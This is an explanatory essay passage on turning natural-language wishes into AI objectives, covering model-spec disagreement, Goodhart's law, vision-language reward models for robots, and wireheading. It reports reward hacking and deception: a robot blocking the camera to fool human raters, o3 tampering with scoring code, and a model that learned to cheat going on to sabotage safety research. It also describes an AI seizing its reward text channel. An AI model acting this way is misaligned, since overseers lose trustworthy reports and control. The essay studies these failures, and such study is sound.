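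Models disagree about harder cases even with a detailed document. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values, and found more than 70,000 on which the responses of twelve leading models differed substantially. They also gave three models the full Model Spec and had them judge whether particular responses complied with it. Each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time, and agreement among all three, corrected for chance, was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

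Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, object that such divergence is only indirect evidence of a flaw in the text. Models may differ because of their training or ability, and if they all resolve a contradiction the same way, there is no divergence. So they audited the text itself, extracting 405 rules from the Model Spec and using a language model to look for situations in which two rules of equal authority could not both be satisfied. It found 13 candidates, and they confirmed five by hand. In one, a user asks the model to add comments to code that contains a syntax error. One rule requires the model to leave everything else unchanged, and another requires it to produce code that runs. Five contradictions in 405 rules is not many, even allowing for ones the audit missed, which suggests that most of the disagreement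 among judges comes from interpretation.

### Which model of humans?

A reader who wants to know what a rule's author intended needs a model of the author. Steiner's headlight example shows how people manage this in conversation, with each driver modeling the other in several layers:

1. He thinks she should check her headlights, so he flashes his.
2. She knows that he is flashing because he thinks she should check hers.
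3. He knows that she will interpret the flash this way.
4. She knows that he is flashing because he expects her to take it as a signal about what he is thinking.

The layers could go on forever but don't need to, because each one can leave out details of the one inside it. By the fourth layer, it may not matter that the first was a crude sketch of the driver. All the layers also fit inside one person's head, with the deeper models as parts of the shallower ones.

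Values seem to call for something similar. They exist only as elements of some model of a person, so Steiner asks "which model of humans?" His answer is the one humans think is best. But finding out which one that is requires a model of their preferences about models, and they may have preferences about that model too. Here each new layer has to contain the whole person from the layer before and judgments about that person, so Steiner worries that the recursion "explodes rather than converging."

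One way out is to look for a model that approves of itself. Let F(M) be the model of humans that people would endorse if M described them correctly. The AI would then look for a model M* such that

M* = F(M*),

and which also stays close to real people. Another way is to stop after a few layers, as conversation does. Both run into the same trouble, which is that people contradict themselves and can't hold a complete model of themselves in mind. F may have no definite value, or there may be several models that approve of themselves and disagree with each other.

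In the short talk *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Steiner gives the example of a smoker who wants to quit. Wanting to quit might mean that the smoker would take a pill that ended the habit, or has certain feelings and ways of talking about it, or would edit a powerful AI's code so that it didn't count smoking as a real preference. Steiner thinks these meanings share a pattern but no essence. An AI working from "human values as of 2020" would have to decide whether this smoker's values in 2020 included cigarettes.

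Acting on a meta-preference can also change the meta-preference a person acts on next. Steiner compares a person's growth to water flowing downhill. The water may settle in a nearby lake, where the person is still recognizably human and perhaps a little more consistent. Or it may run all the way to the ocean, where many different starting points end up in the same place and nothing of the original person remains. Steiner is unsure of the metaphor because real people change in sudden jumps, which makes it hard to say which outcomes are nearby.

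### Values without a single right answer

These difficulties led Steiner to change how he thought about Goodhart's law. The usual argument assumes that a person has True Values, V, and that strongly optimizing the AI's approximation of them, U, will make U and V diverge. In his sequence of posts *Reducing Goodhart*, Steiner argues that humans have no such V. To infer values from a person, one has to decide which atoms count as the person and what to do when the person says different things at different times. A reluctant addict wants heroin according to one model and doesn't according to another, and both models can fit the raw data equally well.

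A commenter objected that this shows only that good values are hard to infer, not that they don't exist. Steiner replied that he was criticizing the naive picture in which one checks an AI's results against a person's actual utility function. He wanted a way to talk about misalignment without such a standard.

His replacement compares inferred values only with other inferred values. Suppose the AI has several acceptable models of Charlie, with values V₁, V₂ and so on. They will mostly agree about whether he should go to the gym today. If the AI pushes the world to an extreme according to V₁, the result will often be bad according to V₂, and Goodhart's law becomes a statement about this divergence. In *Goodhart*, the last post of the sequence, Steiner concludes that an AI should be conservative about going where the models disagree. He thinks the whole notion of human preferences breaks down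 there, and he doesn't think those regions hide an indescribable heaven. One problem he lists as unsolved is how to compare preferences between models that describe the world in different terms, which the AI would have to do before it could measure the divergence.

Steven Byrnes pointed out in the comments that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future is different from the past, especially if we want AI to invent new technologies. An AI that avoided everything unfamiliar would be of little use. Steiner's rule can still work in some of these cases, because the models can agree about something new. On any reasonable model of Charlie, he would approve of a vaccine against a disease he fears, even if nothing like it has existed before. But the rule helps less with inventions that change how people live or what they want, and the choice of model matters most for those inventions.

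Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, describes an even worse case, in which human concepts barely fit the options. He can't give direct examples of options that no human could think of, so he imagines humans who serve ants. In one story, the humans enjoy killing anteaters, so they farm them and release them beside the colonies to spear them. The ants could not have ruled this out in advance, because they can't understand what an anteater farm is. In another, the humans treat the ant hill as sacred and colonize the galaxy to protect it, while the ants stay on Earth, unaware that other planets exist. A wish tied to the values of 2020 might protect people much as these humans protect the ants.

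In the story closest to Steiner's concerns, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand, including whether some would like to travel at nearly the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, since ants that could understand it would no longer be the same ants. Comparing several models of ant preferences wouldn't help, because none would cover this case.

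The argument applies only to an AI that is as far beyond us as we are beyond ants, and Conitzer thinks many alignment researchers have something more modest in mind. He finds it fairly plausible that language, culture and some help from AI could keep extending what people understand. But he sees no reason to be confident that people could come to understand everything important, and mentions quantum physics, which people still struggle to grasp intuitively a century after developing it.

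## Choosing actions from a sentence

Once the AI has a target vector, the remaining step in Steiner's scheme is to program it to choose actions that make the world match the sentence. None of his four functions takes an action as input, so the AI would also have to predict how its actions would change the state of the world. It could then predict the state s that each possible plan leads to and carry out the plan with the highest s · v.

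Steiner thought the scheme helped with the everyday task of turning "Charlie wants to go to the gym" into reasonable actions. He worried about the last step because it subjects the AI's concepts to Goodhart's law. A planner searches for the highest-scoring state it can bring about, which favors states that its concepts overrate. Rohin Shah, who summarized the post for an alignment research newsletter, wrote that the scheme "has no protection against Goodharting."

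### What a small error costs

John Wentworth has pointed out that an imperfect score isn't enough to cause trouble. Let t(s) be the true value of a state and p(s) the AI's score for it, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If s* is the best state available and ŝ is the state with the highest score, then

t(ŝ) ≥ p(ŝ) − ε ≥ p(s*) − ε ≥ t(s*) − 2ε.

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step uses the fact that ŝ has the highest score. So the AI loses at most 2ε, however hard it searches. Wentworth concludes that Goodhart problems "are about generalization, not approximation." They arise when a score is close to the true value in familiar cases but far from it in some others.

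A slightly wrong target vector behaves this way. Suppose the right vector is v and the AI has v + δ. The error in its score for a state s is s · δ, which can be as large as ‖s‖‖δ‖. If no state within the AI's reach is longer than L, the state it chooses scores at most 2‖δ‖L below the best reachable state, as measured by v. A more capable AI can bring about more extreme states, so L grows even if δ stays the same.

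For example, suppose the wish is for Charlie to be fit, and a state consists of two numbers, his fitness and how much his surroundings resemble a gym. The right vector is (1, 0). But fit people in the training data were often in gyms, so the AI's vector is (1, 0.1), and ‖δ‖ = 0.1.

| Plan | State | True value | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie trains with a coach | (4, 1) | 4 | 4.1 |
| Charlie moves his desk into a gym | (3, 3) | 3 | 3.3 |
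| The AI packs Charlie's house with treadmills until he can hardly move | (−5, 100) | −5 | 5 |

If the AI can carry out only the first two plans, L is about 4.2 and the AI can lose at most 0.85. Choosing the desk would lose 1, so the AI is certain to choose the coach. Adding the treadmills as an option raises L to about 100 and the maximum loss to 20. The AI then chooses the treadmills and loses 9.

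Dividing each state's vector by its length would fix this case. The score would then be a cosine similarity, about 0.99 for the coach and 0.05 for the treadmills, and the loss would be at most 2‖δ‖ for an AI of any ability. But this guarantee assumes that a state's true value depends only on its direction in latent space. If the AI gives nearly the same vector to a fit Charlie and to a convincing picture of a fit Charlie, any target vector will give them nearly the same score.

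These limits describe the worst case. What usually happens depends on whether extreme errors are more common than extremely good outcomes. Suppose the score is the true value plus an error, and the AI considers only the top fraction α of plans by score. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on the limits of optimization, describes results on what happens as α shrinks. If the true value has the heavier tail, meaning that extremely good plans are more common than extreme errors, stricter selection keeps helping. If the error has the heavier tail, stricter selection stops helping and eventually lowers the average true value of the selected plans. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proposes definitions of these effects that don't require the error to be independent of the true value. Charlie's case looks like a bad one, because the AI can keep buying treadmills even though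 his body limits how fit he can get.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study agents that pursue a fixed objective defined over outcomes, as Steiner's planner does. They compare two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot running an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward would rearrange the world into something that may look nothing like the one we know. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the performance of these two robots. Under their conditions, an extremely capable agent avoids catastrophe only if its objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. An agent with the right limit on its capabilities can be both safe and useful.

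This complicates Anthis's view that a short command is enough because the model's training text supplies the rest. The command can still be short, but the training text would have to supply all those bits, and the AI would have to use them. The theorem might only partly apply to Steiner's scheme, though, because Marklund and colleagues assume that, given what the designer wants, the objective doesn't depend on the environment. Steiner wanted the AI's interpretation of a wish to improve as it learned about the world.

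Wentworth hopes to find definitions that hold up under any amount of optimization. His example is from electronics. An engineer can make a device's stray radio signal uncorrelated with the secrets inside it, but a clever adversary may still extract them with more complicated statistics. If the mutual information between the signal and the secrets is zero, the adversary can't learn anything about the secrets from the signal alone. A commenter objected that the adversary may have other data. Suppose a secret bit is 1 exactly when the radio bit and a bit of the device's power use differ. Neither bit alone helps in guessing the secret, but together they determine it.

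Steiner doubted that anyone would find such a clean definition for values, since he thought even the way we point to our values was messy. He wanted to change the other parts of the scheme instead, using a decision procedure that puts less stress on the concepts and training that makes choosing actions less of a departure from what the AI has done before.

### Text as a reward

In a later comment, Steiner wrote that language models are not very good at navigating the world by themselves, so people would combine them with other systems that plan and act. If they did this in the obvious way, some parts of the AI would in effect be trying to Goodhart the language model. Robotics researchers have since built many systems roughly like this, in which one model scores camera images against a written instruction and a robot's control policy learns to get high scores.

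Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP to reward a simulated robot for matching a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The reward was the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the sentence and an image of the robot. One of the researchers watched the results and judged that the robot succeeded in 100% of trials for five of eight poses, including the lotus position and the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of trials and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. Standing on one leg may be impossible for this robot because it has round feet. CLIP probably couldn't distinguish the two arm poses from ordinary standing, which looks very similar. The robot learned to kneel only with the largest of four CLIP models, which Rocamonde and colleagues took as a sign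 that better models would make better rewards. They left it to later work to test how well such rewards hold up under optimization.

Rewards based on a vision-language model's judgment often fail when a robot is trained on them. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to assemble a nut, using only a vision-language model's judgment of whether it had succeeded. The reward went up during training, but the arm never completed the task. In tasks like this, the model often classified an attempt as successful when the arm had only picked up the object. *RoboReward* (2026) documents similar mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model that Google DeepMind trained on robotics data. It gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a monkey above a towel, and two out of five to a robot that had opened a drawer.

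Gumbsch and colleagues improved the judge by changing its instruction. A second model rewrote the instruction repeatedly, using 3 to 10 demonstrations in which people had marked the moment of success, and kept each version that made the judge more accurate. Because they cared far more about avoiding false successes than about recognizing true ones, the search could settle on an instruction under which nothing counts as success. To avoid this, they ran the search several times and kept the best result. The new instructions worked better in several simulated tasks and allowed a real robot to learn to put a lid on a pot. The method needs marked examples of success, so it wouldn't help with Steiner's wish.

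If rewriting an instruction can improve the reward that much, small differences in wording may also do damage. Steiner had hoped that small changes to the target vector would be harmless, and Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) ran a good test of a similar hope in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*. They collected 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 paraphrases of the instructions, after removing any paraphrase that one of three language models flagged as changing the meaning. Then they counted the recordings that a judge model scored as a failure under one wording and a success under another. With synonyms, GPT-5.1's scores conflicted on 15% of recordings. When the paraphrase described the desired result instead of the action, or the reverse, GPT-5.1's scores conflicted on 30% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's on 61%. Bigger models were not reliably more consistent. Two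 small models trained to score robots had conflicting scores on only 9% and 11% of recordings with these harder paraphrases, so the problem may shrink with the right training.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a failure that is easier to miss. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using rewards from a judge called Robometer. Before training, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of trials and the upper drawer alone in 14.1%. The table shows how training changed these rates, in percentage points.

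| Reward | Middle drawer opened | Wrong drawer opened instead |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer, with other objects put back | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Robometer scored opening the wrong drawer, which looked like progress, nearly as highly as opening the right one. Its average scores hid this problem, because successes scored well above failures overall and most failures were trials in which the robot got nowhere. The robot was also succeeding more often, so its success rate alone would not have revealed the problem.

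Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the best policy when training rewards high scores and penalizes departures from the robot's original behavior:

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β).

Here π₀(x) is the original probability of an outcome, r(x) is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose, with made-up rewards, that the right drawer earns 0.6, the wrong drawer 0.55, and making no progress 0.1, and that β is 0.5. If the robot originally succeeds in 17% of trials, chooses the wrong drawer in 14%, and makes no progress in 69%, the formula changes these to about 31%, 23% and 46%. Success and wrong drawers both become more common because they replace trials with no progress, which earn much less.

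Steiner asks for a gentler decision procedure than always choosing the highest score, and one natural answer is to penalize departures from familiar behavior. In this case, the penalty would still let the wrong behavior grow. It can also fail completely when rewards have a heavy tail. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* cites a proof that, for such rewards, there is always a policy with a small penalty, an arbitrarily high score and a low true reward.

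The repair in the last row of the table scored each trial again, on images in which every object the instruction didn't mention was back where it started, so opening the wrong drawer earned no reward. On a physical robot arm, training with the ordinary Robometer reward also raised the share of wrong-drawer trials from 8.3% to 24.2%, compared with 10.8% for the repaired reward. The repair depends on knowing which objects an instruction is about. That is fairly clear for a drawer, but a wish about human values concerns almost everything in the world.

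### Tampering with the text

Steiner's AI learns its concepts partly from sentences that people supply, so it might also get a good result by taking control of those sentences. The commenter who had pictured the AI getting a reward for the text "you did what we wanted" raised this problem, called wireheading in the 2019 discussion. An agent that wants to receive that text can get it by seizing the channel and sending the text to itself. The commenter didn't think it would help to train separate networks for observations and text, or to change the goal according to the text.

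Steiner agreed that this was a serious problem and traced it to the labeled pairs of sentences and observations. The most accurate way to predict the sentences is to model the physical process that produces them, such as somebody typing on a keyboard. An AI that learned only from these pairs would tend to understand "human values satisfied" as a fact about the keyboard. Designers could penalize that interpretation during training, but they would have to hope they had set the penalty correctly.

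He thought the unpaired training would counteract this. In ordinary text, "human values are highly satisfied" appears alongside descriptions of people whose lives are going well. If the AI filled its text channel with that sentence, the patterns shared by language and the world would suggest a different description, perhaps of an AI doing nothing, or of tiny machines guarding the channel. So a target vector learned from those patterns would give the AI no reason to seize the channel.

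Partway through this answer, Steiner began to doubt it. With unlimited computing power, unpaired training would also learn how the text depends on the physical channel. It would still learn the usual correspondence between descriptions and reality, and he thought it should be able to distinguish reality from text about reality, but he said he needed to think about whether this mattered. His answer shows that the AI could have the right concept, but it would also have the concept of the keyboard, and the two match on every example in which people type the truth. Something in the training has to make the words refer to the right concept, which is the problem of alien concepts again.

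Less capable systems have already done a crude version of this. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention an agent trained with human approval to grasp a ball. It instead learned to hold its arm between the camera and the ball, so that the people watching thought it had succeeded.

### Understanding and obeying

Shah was more optimistic than Steiner. He expected ordinary machine learning research to produce common sense somehow, and thought an AI with common sense might interpret instructions correctly if people simply wrote them in natural language. He was much less worried about an AI adopting dangerous subgoals in that case, because understanding what we mean includes understanding "don't pursue this instruction literally to extremes." But he thought somebody still had to work out how to turn instructions into actions.

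That last step is very important to his argument. An AI might be able to explain that Charlie doesn't want a house full of treadmills, but if it chooses plans by s · v, its explanation has no effect on what it does, and nothing in a linear score corresponds to "enough." A designer could instead have the AI check whether Charlie would object to each plan. This seems much better, but if the AI then searches for the plan with the most favorable answer, it is using that answer as a score.

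Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought language agents would avoid much of the trouble. A language agent combines a language model with files that state its goals, beliefs and plans in ordinary language. A program has the model read the files, make a plan and revise it as things happen. In one simulated town, an agent named Sam Moore had the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking neighbors for their votes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast such agents with a robot that was supposed to learn to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom, and it learned to flip the brick over instead. A language agent's file can state the goal of stacking the bricks directly, so its designers don't have to represent that goal with a formula.

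They argue that this makes alignment so much easier that people should divide their estimated chance of losing control of advanced AI by about ten. But the language model that reads the file also comes from training. In one of their own examples, InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to give helpful answers to harmless questions, explained how to steal without getting caught. Developers have since trained language models for agent work by rewarding them for completing tasks, which brings back the scoring formulas that the design was supposed to avoid.

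GPT-4 led to a related argument about what people had originally feared. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argued that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger worked, had seen it as a major problem to specify which outcomes are valuable in a form that people could use. He said explicitly that MIRI had not predicted that AIs would fail to understand human values. But he argued that GPT-4 could now tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person, and he thought this should make MIRI somewhat more optimistic.

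Yudkowsky and Bensinger replied that knowing what people value was never the hard part. Bensinger said the main difficulty was aiming a superintelligent AI reliably at any specific goal. He considered choosing the right goal a smaller, additional problem, and said good language understanding did little to solve either. Another commenter thought Barnett used "human values" to mean what people say when asked, which GPT-4 could supply, while MIRI meant something closer to what people would conclude after idealized reflection.

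Evidence from OpenAI's o3 model supports the distinction between knowing what a user wants and doing it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that o3 sometimes interfered with the code that measured its performance, for example to make a program appear faster than it was. When METR asked whether this was what the user wanted, o3 answered that it wasn't. The behavior is more likely to have come from training that rewarded o3 for high scores, including some that it had obtained by cheating, than from a failure to understand the request.

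Even so, how developers phrase instructions can change what a model learns from such rewards. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, trained a model on programming tasks in which it could cheat. As it learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in unrelated situations, even sabotaging research on AI safety. When the training instructions said that cheating on these tasks was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the bad behavior elsewhere disappeared. Perhaps cheating with permission does less to teach a model to ignore what people want. This partly supports Shah's side, since the model's understanding of a sentence affected how training changed it. But the sentence didn't stop the cheating, and the developers had to know about the cheating before they could write that sentence.

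Barnett's narrower claim also holds, because a model that can identify which outcomes are good is useful. People can consult it about a plan, and it will probably give a sensible answer if the plan resembles things people have written about. Using it as the target of a search is much riskier. Robometer's scores were fairly accurate for what the robot did before training, but training on its scores still taught the robot to open the wrong drawer.
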